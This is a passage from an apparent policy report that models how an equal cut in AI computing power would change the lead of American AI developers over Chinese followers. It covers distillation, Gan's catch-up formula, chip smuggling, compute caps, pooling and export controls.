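If training efficiency tripled each year and compute were cut by 90 percent, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 4.2 years before a new training run could match the leader's old model. If distillation made the follower's training two to four times as efficient, it would need 2.9 to 3.6 years, still longer than a two-year cut. For a narrow skill such as competition mathematics, distillation may reduce the compute needed a hundredfold or more, so the follower could catch up almost immediately. A leader could stay well ahead in general ability but lose its lead in the skill that most worried a government. Zhipu's interest in cyber capabilities shows that followers do target particular skills.

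A new training run would also take longer than training the follower's existing model on the best outputs it could find, which would take days or weeks. How much this faster method would improve the model is uncertain, because the leading Chinese models have already learned from Claude and other American models. More examples could narrow the remaining gap between the Chinese models and the ones they learned from, but the Chinese models could not move ahead without further learning of their own.

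Leaders can distil as well. After a cut, a leader could use its largest model to teach a smaller one that needs much less computing power to run, and so serve more customers or run more research assistants on the same chips. The leader would have the larger model's full reasoning and probabilities, which distillers of closed models lack. The follower's advantage from distillation is access to a better model than its own, since both sides save computing power by making models smaller.

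### If leaders withhold their best models

Anthropic has already shown that a leader can afford to keep its strongest model out of followers' reach for a while. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April but kept all models of that class from the public until June, partly because Mythos was so good at getting past cyber defences. Selected partners could use it in the meantime. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil the versions of Mythos that were still unavailable to the public. Lambert had predicted in February that no leading company would soon stop selling access to its models, and companies do still sell access to most of them.

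A cut would give leaders more reason to withhold their best models. The largest models take the most computing power to run, so a leader with few chips might keep its best model for research and sell a smaller version. It would lose some revenue, but less than it would today, because it wouldn't have enough chips to serve the large model to many customers anyway. Followers would then be training on the outputs of a weaker model.

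Whether followers can train on leaders' outputs would matter mainly for improvements that leaders made during the cut. Suppose a leader doubles the effective compute behind its best model each year through post-training. If it sells access to each new version, followers can learn much of the improvement from the outputs at little cost, and the leader barely extends its lead. If it keeps the new versions private, followers have to find the same improvement by trial and error with a tenth of their chips. Withholding new versions could therefore widen a lead that would otherwise have stayed level or shrunk, while outsiders comparing public models would see no change.

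It would do much less to protect the lead that existed on the day of the cut. Followers would still have the outputs they had collected from models already on sale, and they could keep training on those outputs for as long as doing so improved their own models.

Withholding a model also works only if the other leaders withhold theirs. The top American companies are usually within a few months of one another, so if one kept selling its best model, followers could train on outputs almost as good as those they had lost. A cut would raise the price of every answer, which would tempt each company to keep selling while the others withheld.

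## How long followers take to catch a leader that stops or slows

If every leader stopped improving its models, followers could still learn from what the leaders had already built. They would have less left to learn each month, so they would catch up more and more slowly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, turns this idea into a formula for catch-up time. Most of the paper is about whether rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development, but with a few changes, its model of a follower also works for an equal cut.

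### A follower's two sources of progress

Gan assumes a follower improves through its own research and diffusion. In the simplest version, its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *d*, of the capability gap, *G*, each month. The follower's speed is therefore *a* + *d* × *G*.

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed. A gap that started at *G* has this size after *t* months:

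gap = (*G* + *a* / *d*) × e<sup>−*dt*</sup> − *a* / *d*

The follower catches up when the gap reaches zero. Solving for the time gives

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*, where *u* = *d* × *G* / *a*

The ratio *u* compares what the follower gains from diffusion with what it gains from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research adds 2.4 units a month. The follower then takes about 16 months to catch up. It gains 13 units a month at first, a pace that would close the gap in less than eight months, but diffusion adds less as the gap shrinks. It adds 5.3 units a month when the gap is 50 units and about one when the gap is 10, so the follower covers the last stretch mostly by its own research.

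The eight months in this example are also the calendar lag, if the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped. Catch-up time is the lag multiplied by (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*. This factor is one for a follower that learns nothing from the leader. The more a follower relies on diffusion, the longer it takes to catch a leader that has stopped.

### Where the 12 months come from

Gan sets the follower's lag at six months and its catch-up time at 12 months. Both figures are based on the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. The group thinks the raw American lead over China is about four to eight months and estimates China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gives no measurements for either figure, and Gan calls them judgments.

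When the model is fitted to these targets, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The 81 percent follows almost directly from the belief that catching up takes twice as long as the lag, so it is not an independent finding about how much China copies. At constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time would imply a share of 94 percent with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag.

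The example above used nearly the same values of *a* and *d* and gave 16 months instead of 12. In Gan's full model, compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research, so the follower's research accelerates while it catches up. Most of the difference comes from the growth in compute. A cut would stop that growth, so the constant-speed formula is a better fit for a cut.

The scenario also starts in the future, when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning. The AI Futures Project team's median forecasts for a similar milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Diffusion could be faster or slower by then.

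The compute ratio gives a rough check on the 12-month figure. Under the square-root rule for research compute, which Gan also uses, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, about China's position relative to the United States, would do its own research a quarter as fast as the leader. If it keeps pace six months behind, diffusion must supply the other three-quarters of its progress, and the formula gives a catch-up time of 11 months. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would need about 10 months. These calculations are this report's own and assume equally good researchers on both sides. They make a catch-up time of about a year plausible if the lag is in fact six months. Gan's fitted follower is weaker, doing its own research only as fast as a developer with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would.

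### A leader that slows

A leader that keeps moving at speed *v* adds to the gap while the follower closes it, so the gap settles at (*v* − *a*) / *d*, where the two rates balance. The follower never overtakes if *v* is at least *a*, but eventually does if *v* is smaller, unless the leader finishes development first.

In Gan's scenario, a leader could slow down a lot before a follower still going at full speed overtook it. At full speed, the leader spends half of its compute on capabilities research. It would need to spend only about 0.86 percent of its compute on that research to stay ahead, because diffusion stops helping a follower that has caught up. If the leader spent 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

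If a leader stayed near the minimum, its rival's catch-up time would fall almost to zero at some point, and even a brief stop then would let the rival catch up. If the leader uses 5 percent of its compute for capabilities and 25 percent for safety research, catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months, compared with 9.9 months in a full-speed race.

A leader that loses its place may also regain it. In one of Gan's runs, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first, in month 39.6. This happens because the leader's compute keeps growing during the pause, and the follower slows sharply once it has nobody to learn from. The run assumes that the leader can immediately make good use of three years of new chips. AI Impacts doubts that developers can catch up so completely after a pause. An equal cut would also leave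 them with no new chips to save up.

### The same cut for everyone

Gan doesn't consider a compute cut that falls equally on leader and follower, so the results here come from this report's own extension of the model. Suppose the follower has been keeping pace six months behind, and the gap is steady at (*v* − *a*) / *d* when the cut begins. By the square-root rule, the cut multiplies the speed of both developers' own research by a factor *s*, which is 0.32 for a 90 percent cut and 0.1 for a 99 percent cut.

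If diffusion still closes the same share of the gap each month, the gap settles at *s* times its old size. On the way there, it follows

gap after *t* months / old gap = *s* + (1 − *s*) × e<sup>−*dt*</sup>

The table uses Gan's 10.6 percent a month for *d* and adds two cases in which diffusion slows down as well.

| Cut | Diffusion during the cut | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months | Gap once settled | Calendar lag once settled |
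|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Unaffected | 51% of old gap | 37% | 32% | 6 months |
| 90% | Half as fast | 83% | 74% | 63% | 12 months |
| 90% | Slowed as much as research | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19 months |
| 99% | Unaffected | 35% | 17% | 10% | 6 months |
| 99% | Half as fast | 62% | 42% | 20% | 12 months |
| 99% | Slowed as much as research | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 years |

Once the follower's lag in calendar time settles, it equals the gap divided by the leader's speed. If the cut doesn't affect diffusion, the gap and the speed shrink in the same proportion, so the lag slowly returns to six months. Under a 90 percent cut, it first rises to about 10 months, because the slowed follower is covering ground that the leader crossed at its old speed. After two years the lag is still seven months.

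If diffusion slows as much as research does, everything happens as before, only more slowly. The gap between the leader and its followers stays the same size, but the lag in months more than triples under a 90 percent cut.

The gap narrows only if diffusion slows less than research does, and it grows if diffusion slows more. For example, if diffusion fell to a fifth of its old rate, a 90 percent cut in computing power would widen the gap by 13 percent in one year and 23 percent in two. Leaders might slow diffusion this much by withholding their best models and publishing less.

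The follower does not overtake the leader in any of these cases, because the cut slows *v* and *a* equally and *v* remains larger. A cut that fell only on the leader could let the follower overtake. If the leader lost 90 percent of its compute and the follower got 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, the gap would settle at 16 percent of its old size. If the leader lost 99 percent, the follower would overtake it after about 22 months.

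With an equal cut, followers also take longer to catch a leader that stops research altogether, perhaps to keep serving customers with its remaining chips. At constant speeds, the follower's catch-up time would rise from 16 months to about 25 under a 90 percent cut and about 36 under a 99 percent cut, even if the cut did not affect diffusion. Both times are longer than the cut would last.

### Assumptions that could change the answer

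The assumption that diffusion needs no compute is doubtful. In the table's first row, the follower would match the leader's old model after only 10 months. The earlier calculation for new training runs gave 4.2 years if methods improved threefold a year, and 1.7 years if they improved sixteenfold. The follower catches up sooner in the table because learning from the leader raises its capability directly, whether or not it has the chips to train a better model. That may be roughly right for post-training, but not for improvements that need a new base model. The rows in which diffusion slows are therefore more realistic, though nobody knows how much it would slow.

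The rate of diffusion matters less. With a 12-month catch-up time, lags of four to eight months imply rates of about 24 to 7 percent a month. If a 90 percent cut left diffusion unaffected, the gap would then be 36 to 60 percent of its old size after one year and 32 to 43 percent after two. The square-root rule has a larger effect. If research speed were proportional to compute, a 90 percent cut would have the effects that the table gives for a 99 percent cut.

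The rule might also hold for leaders but not for followers. A follower that relies on small experiments could slow less than a leader that depends on large ones. In the extreme case, the follower's own research wouldn't slow at all, as if only the leader's computing power had been cut. The follower could then overtake the leader during a two-year cut of 99 percent, but not during one of 90 percent.

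There is some evidence that developers gain more when they are further behind, as the diffusion term implies. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compares 12 developers across eight categories, such as coding and creative writing. It uses scores from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. For every additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release improved by an additional 4.8 points. Diffusion at Gan's rate would close 48% of a gap in about six months.

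The match is weaker support than it seems. Raman and colleagues found that developers catch up particularly where they are weak, rather than simply where a rival is unusually strong. A developer might improve quickly in a weak category because easy gains remain there, without learning anything from the leader. If so, part of what looks like diffusion is the follower's own research, which a cut in computing power would slow. The study is observational, and they don't claim to show what causes the convergence.

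The same data cast doubt on the assumption that the gap is steady before a cut. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the distance from the top model to the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and the distance to the fiftieth by 66 percent. If a gap is already closing when a cut begins, the cut may explain little of any later narrowing.

Gan's model also has only one follower, which learns from one leader. In practice, weak followers also learn from the best open-weight models, so the gaps among followers might shrink faster than the gap to the leader.

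The formula doesn't cover theft, because a thief who copies the weights of the best model closes the whole gap at once. The AI Futures Project thinks that American companies are far from secure against other states, so if the United States raced to superhuman AI, China could get the same capabilities almost immediately by stealing them. It suggests that the United States might end up further ahead if it slowed down and spent the time on security. The same argument would apply to an equal cut if the leaders used the time to improve their security.

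### Whether followers would slow down too

In the public debate, people usually ask what China would do if only American companies slowed. The Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier and American developers to the boat. The skier can briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it, and when the boat slows, so does the skier. On this view, America could slow alone without losing its lead.

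In Gan's terms, a water-skier is a follower with no research of its own, so *a* is zero. A follower with some research of its own slows down when the leader stops, but eventually catches up. At the fitted rate, its speed falls to about half after six months and a little over a quarter after a year. The water-skier comparison therefore describes the first year well but not the eventual outcome.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* instead compares following to cycling, in which a rider saves energy by "drafting" behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, but Chinese developers also adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, buy the same training environments for less, and pick up ideas from blog posts and parties in San Francisco. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without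 drafting. The larger figure is close to Gan's 12 months, but it measures the lag behind a leader that keeps moving while the follower learns nothing from it, whereas Gan's is the time needed to catch a leader that has stopped.

ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' compute or methods would eliminate a substantial part of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it, partly because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Giving up a large share of compute therefore reduces the lead less than people expect. Longer delays before release might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese developers learn from released American models. If that learning saves them six months and American companies hold their models back for six months longer, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from.

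One objection to the view that Chinese developers depend on American models is that they also innovate. The Hindustan Times notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. The count doesn't show where they work, so it is weak evidence about China's own research. The essay *America First* offers better evidence. It argues for the dependence view but grants that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques now central to American models. It also calls the case for dependence speculation and asks for measurements of how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

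La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA* (2026) takes the opposite position, warning that the gap could disappear much sooner than expected if American companies slowed while China kept its speed, since Chinese developers would have time to improve their models and chips. But the two sides disagree about whether China could keep its speed, and the article doesn't explain how it would.

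ByteDance is the closest thing to a test of how a follower does without distillation, and according to its founder it was falling behind. This suggests that distillation matters a good deal to the speed of a company with plenty of money and engineers. However, ByteDance is only one company, and its Chinese rivals were still distilling while the American frontier kept advancing.

Followers' dependence on the leader matters less under an equal cut than when only one country slows down. In the extension of Gan's model, the gap settles at the same fraction of its old size whether the follower got 20 or 80 percent of its progress from diffusion, as long as it was keeping pace beforehand. That fraction depends on how much diffusion slows compared with research. If the leader stops and a follower continues, the follower poses less risk if it depends heavily on the leader, but an equal cut slows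 the follower's own research anyway.

Some Chinese researchers expect that a general slowdown would keep them behind. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) quotes Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models. He wrote that a pause is a precaution for market leaders but threatens to close the frontier to rising companies before they can compete. He was writing about competition between companies and did not estimate the gap.

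In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace but wanted to combine it with tighter limits on chips, distillation and the theft of weights. Exame quotes him as saying that these measures, done well, would significantly widen the American lead over three to five years. In the model, such measures lower *a* and *d* for the follower alone. Halving diffusion lengthens Gan's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

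### The company pauses of 2026

Two leading companies paused some work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and was not reacting to an incident.

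The gap seems to have widened, judging by the projection in Tom's Hardware of a lag of up to nine months. It should have narrowed if followers kept their own pace, so someone who believes that Chinese progress depends on American progress could take this as confirmation.

But the pauses were too small to have much visible effect on the gap. Even if every frontier American developer had stopped for six weeks, Gan's model implies that the gap would have shrunk by only about a fifth. If the gap was eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would have shrunk by less than two points, which is well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. In fact, other companies carried on, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects. Anthropic's delay also came too late to affect the November comparison, because a model whose training was pushed from November to January would not have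 been on sale by November even without the delay.

Other changes in the same months held followers back, including the tighter rules on renting chips and the stronger defences against distillation. DeepSeek was also moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek was struggling with American companies hiding their models' reasoning. These changes would have widened the gap whether or not any leader paused.

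The new tests in Artificial Analysis's index, including one that measures how often a model makes things up, also account for a little of the widening. American companies also released stronger models during the autumn, such as Claude Fable 5.2. Training for these models had probably finished or nearly finished before the pauses could affect it.

The autumn of 2026 therefore provides no good estimate of how followers behave when leaders stop. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if its security work has not progressed enough by January. Even a longer delay would test Gan's 12-month figure only if the other leading companies also stopped, because followers could otherwise learn from those companies' new models.

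## Cuts that are equal on paper and unequal in effect

The calculations so far assume that a 90 percent cut takes 90 percent of every developer's compute. In practice, a developer might keep some chips out of the cut, pool its remaining chips with other developers', or stop serving customers to free compute for research. Any of these would change the balance between leader and follower, even if the rule treated them alike.

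### How much evasion would close the gap

Suppose a share *p* of the compute under the cut stays on, so *p* is 0.1 for a 90 percent cut and 0.01 for a 99 percent cut. A follower keeps a share *h* of its chips outside the cut, either by hiding them or because the rules exempt them. It then has *h* + (1 − *h*)*p* of its old compute, while a leader that complies fully has *p* of its own. If the leader started with ten times as much, the follower draws level when

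*h* = 9*p* / (1 − *p*)

To match the leader, the follower would have to keep all its chips running under a 90 percent cut, but only about 9 percent of them under a 99 percent cut.

| Share of the follower's chips outside the cut | Compute ratio after a 90% cut | Compute ratio after a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.3 |

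Small evasion matters more under a deeper cut because the hidden compute is larger relative to the legal compute that remains. A hidden chip does as much work as ten declared chips after a 90 percent cut, and as much as a hundred after a 99 percent cut.

Leaders could hide chips too. If both sides hid the same share of their chips, the leader would still have ten times the follower's compute. A leader that hid 1 percent of its chips from a 99 percent cut would have twice its permitted compute, and the follower would have to hide 19 percent of its own chips to match it.

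A follower that caught up with the leader in compute would not immediately have an equally good model. If methods improved threefold a year, then under a 90 percent cut it would still need 2.1 years before a new training run could match the leader's old model, compared with 4.2 years if it had not caught up. Under a 99 percent cut, it would need 4.2 years instead of 6.3.

### Smuggled chips

The trade in banned chips gives some idea of how large *h* could be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines court cases and press reports about missing chips with evidence on how many dealers sell them in China. Its least certain input is the share of smuggling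 that anyone has noticed, which could be from 10 to 80 percent.

If a third of China's compute escaped the cut while all American compute was subject to it, the resulting national balance would depend on the starting ratio, which is uncertain. 80,000 Hours put the American advantage at 16-fold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which implies an advantage of about sevenfold. Under a 90 percent cut, the American advantage would fall to roughly two- to fourfold. Under a 99 percent cut, China would have two to five times as much compute as the United States. China would still come out ahead under the 99 percent cut if the American advantage started at 16-fold and only about a fifth of China's compute escaped, which is the low end of the smuggling estimate.

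Barnett points out that even a small share of untracked chips can matter if there are enough of them for a large secret training run. If a tenth of the estimated smuggled compute were gathered in one place and ran at 40 percent of peak speed, it could repeat a run of GPT-5's estimated size in about a month. Gathering that much may be hard, because dealers have sold many of the chips a few hundred at a time. Barnett also thinks governments might stockpile chips before a ban and refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

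Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. A hardware switch like Buterin's would also stop any smuggled chip that contained one, so smuggling is mainly a problem for a cut that relies on registers and inspections.

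### Old, consumer and Chinese-made chips

A switch can't stop chips made before factories began fitting it. According to IFP, an American think tank, developers have kept training frontier models on older generations of chips for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's previous generation.

Old chips, which have no switch, would shrink as a share of the total because sales are growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in computing power sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and nobody retired old chips, they would make up 40 percent of the world's compute one year after factories began fitting switches, 16 percent after two years and 6 percent after three. Switching off all the chips that have one would cut compute by 90 percent after two and a half years, but by 99 percent only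 after five. If every new chip had a switch from January 2027, a 99 percent cut would become possible around the start of 2032, or sooner if governments also collected the old chips.

During such a cut, each developer would have only its old chips, so the ratio of compute between developers would return to what it was when factories began fitting the switch. A leader that had since widened its lead by buying more new chips than its followers would lose that gain.

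Buterin would exempt consumer hardware, and Chinese companies already use it for AI. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards, which fall just below the limits in American export rules. If each card did a fifth of an H100's work, a million of them would equal about a tenth of the compute China had at the end of 2025. That is close to the 9 percent that matters under a 99 percent cut.

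However, gaming cards are hard to combine for a large training run because the connections between them are slow. American companies could also buy these cards, and have more money to spend. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A consumer exemption would help followers most at the beginning, before leaders had stocked up too.

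Chips that China makes itself would be harder for others to control. The Chinese government could refuse to fit the switch, or fit one that it could override. Without a cut, these chips hardly affect the balance, because Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But a 99 percent cut would leave 1 percent of Nvidia's output running. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Horinger kept running at full capacity, Colossus 2 would still have more capacity running after a 90 percent cut, but after a 99 percent cut Horinger would have about seven times as much as Colossus 2.

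Huawei's position could weaken because China struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei could remain at around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply of usable memory would raise that figure only to about 11 percent.

The chips are also less reliable for training. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expects it to be clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If they can, a 99 percent cut that did not affect China's own chips would probably leave China with the larger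 share of the world's usable training compute.

### Percentage cuts and caps

A compute cap would change the ratio even if nobody cheated. The table compares each of two percentage cuts with the cap that would leave the leader with the same number of chips.

| | Before | 90% cut | Cap of 10,000 chips | 99% cut | Cap of 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
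| Follower | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Small developer | 500 | 50 | 500 | 5 | 500 |
| Ratio of leader to follower | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The cap of 10,000 chips doesn't reduce the follower's compute, while the leader loses nine-tenths of its own. Under the cap of 1,000, the follower loses nine-tenths of its compute but still has as much as the leader. In Gan's model, two developers with equal compute do their own research equally fast, so diffusion would steadily close the gap between them.

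Evasion is also more dangerous for the leader under a cap. Both sides start with equal compute, so any chips the follower hides put it ahead. If the follower in the table hid a tenth of its chips under the lower cap, it would have twice the leader's compute.

The effect of a cap also depends on what counts as one developer. A leader with 100,000 chips could split into ten companies of 10,000 each and lose nothing under the higher cap if the companies shared their results. Splitting up makes no difference under a percentage cut, because cutting each company's chips by the same percentage cuts the total by that percentage.

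Barnett's plan would instead limit the size of each training run. States would ban runs above a certain amount of compute, gather all large clusters into monitored data centres, and restrict research that made the limit less effective. The follower could then train a model as large as the leader's, but the leader could still carry out ten such runs for each of the follower's and serve ten times as many customers. The plan falls between the other two because it removes the leader's advantage in model size but not in experiments.

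### Pooling what remains

Compute helps most when one project controls it. Even after an equal percentage cut, a country with far fewer chips than its rival can have the largest single project if its companies pool their chips and the rival's companies don't.

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had about 15 percent. By the same estimate, Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15 percent, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. Google had about 15 times as much compute as DeepSeek, while the United States had only five times as much as China.

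In the group's scenario, China begins to concentrate its compute in 2026 and puts 10 percent of the world total into one national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent by then, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the largest Chinese project. The group considers almost complete Chinese concentration a conservative assumption, meaning one that favours China. If China pooled its whole 15 percent and no American company had more than 10, the Chinese project would be the largest in the world.

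A 90 percent cut would give Chinese companies a stronger reason to merge. If a pooled project had 10 percent of the world's compute before the cut, it would keep 1 percent of that original total, as much as DeepSeek had before the cut. Pooling could therefore protect China's best researchers from the cut entirely, by giving them the compute of every other Chinese developer.

Pooling would also make evasion more effective. If a leader has only twice a follower's compute, the follower can match it by keeping 11 percent of its own chips out of a 90 percent cut, or 1 percent out of a 99 percent cut.

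More recent figures make this less likely to put China in front. If China has 10 percent of the world's compute, as Epoch AI's customs data suggest, two-thirds of that would be less than 7 percent, and an American company with 15 to 20 percent would keep a two- to threefold advantage. Merging is also difficult because Chinese developers use a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware with different software, and many of the chips they use are abroad. There was little sign of a national project in late 2026, when Moonshot was looking on its own for chips to rent in Europe.

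American companies could pool their chips too, which would roughly restore the national ratio. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But most frontier developers run their models on chips that belong to someone else, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

If each owner had to switch off 90 percent of its chips, it would need to choose which customers to serve with the rest. Google could reserve its remaining chips for its own Gemini models. Developers that rent would depend on their contracts, so two with the same compute before the cut could have very different amounts after it. An equal cut for owners might therefore reorder the top American companies, and a foreign renter such as Moonshot could be among the first to lose access.

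### Customers and research

Developers that lose the same share of their computing power can keep different amounts for research. Suppose a leader has 100,000 chips and uses 40 percent of them to serve customers, while a follower has 10,000 and uses 20 percent. The leader has 60,000 chips for research and the follower has 8,000, a ratio of 7.5. After a 90 percent cut, the research ratio depends on how each divides its remaining chips between customers and research.

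| Choice after a 90% cut | Leader's research chips | Follower's research chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their old split | 6,000 | 800 | 7.5 |
| Leader uses 90% for customers, follower stops serving | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Leader stops serving, follower keeps its old split | 10,000 | 800 | 12.5 |

Leading companies have more customers to lose. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. Companies that depend on income from their customers would find it hard to turn most of them away. A follower with government funding or another profitable business could do so more easily. Developers of open-weight models have a further advantage, because their users can run the models themselves.

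On the other hand, the leader could shift compute from serving customers to research. If it raised prices, it might keep much of its revenue while serving far fewer people. Investors would probably tolerate this for longer if they expected the compute to return within a year or two.

Authorities could try to preserve the balance by separately cutting the computing power used for research and for serving customers. They would then have to know what each chip was doing. Barnett says a monitoring system must distinguish training from ordinary use without being too intrusive. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model in training spends much of its time writing answers, just as it does for customers.

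The effect of a cut also depends on how computing power is measured. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, partly because the speed of answers also depends on a chip's memory and connections. If the cut applied to arithmetic operations, a developer would keep its newest chips and serve more customers with the same permitted compute. It would then have more compute left for research than a rival with only older chips.

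### Export controls as a cut for followers alone

American export controls reduce followers' compute but not the leaders'. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lost half of it, the leader would go from having 10 times as much compute to having 20 times as much. Some of the lost chips may go to the leader's side, since 80,000 Hours notes that American buyers get most of the chips China doesn't.

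In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of advanced American computing power. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, to stop companies from spreading their work over many small sites. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such customers.

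The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule is therefore unlikely to explain why Zhipu did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November as planned. Tom's Hardware attributes Zhipu's delays to reduced access to chips. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

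Zhipu's response fits the expectation that a follower short of compute will improve its old model before it trains a new one. GLM-5.5 was supposed to have about 3 trillion parameters. In late November the company instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times as large.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access, according to a person with knowledge of its operations. If each release takes a fixed amount of compute, doubling the interval corresponds to losing half of Moonshot's compute. By the same reasoning, a 90 percent cut would stretch the interval from six months to five years,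 though in practice Moonshot would release smaller models or improve old ones.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation have a more immediate effect on Chinese developers than limits on rented compute, because they slow the post-training behind intermediate releases. The compute limits, he said, mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. He expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable later.

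These reports fit the view that copying doesn't save followers from having to train a new base model. But the evidence is mostly forecasts by unnamed people, and in the autumn of 2026 the leaders were still improving their models at or near full scale. A wider gap under export controls is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the leaders also lost 90 percent of their compute.

A later equal cut would preserve whatever ratio of computing power the controls had produced, so the controls would still affect the outcome. But a follower that had switched to domestic chips in the meantime would have more hardware that no foreign authority could turn off.

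## Racing pressure when the compute returns

When a cut ends, every developer gets its chips back, and a developer that fears losing its place has a reason to skip tests or release a model too early. This racing pressure depends partly on how far apart the rivals are. The usual view is that a smaller lead increases the pressure, but in some models of technology races, the follower takes the greatest risks when it is some way behind.

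### How a lead leaves room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0 if they don't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

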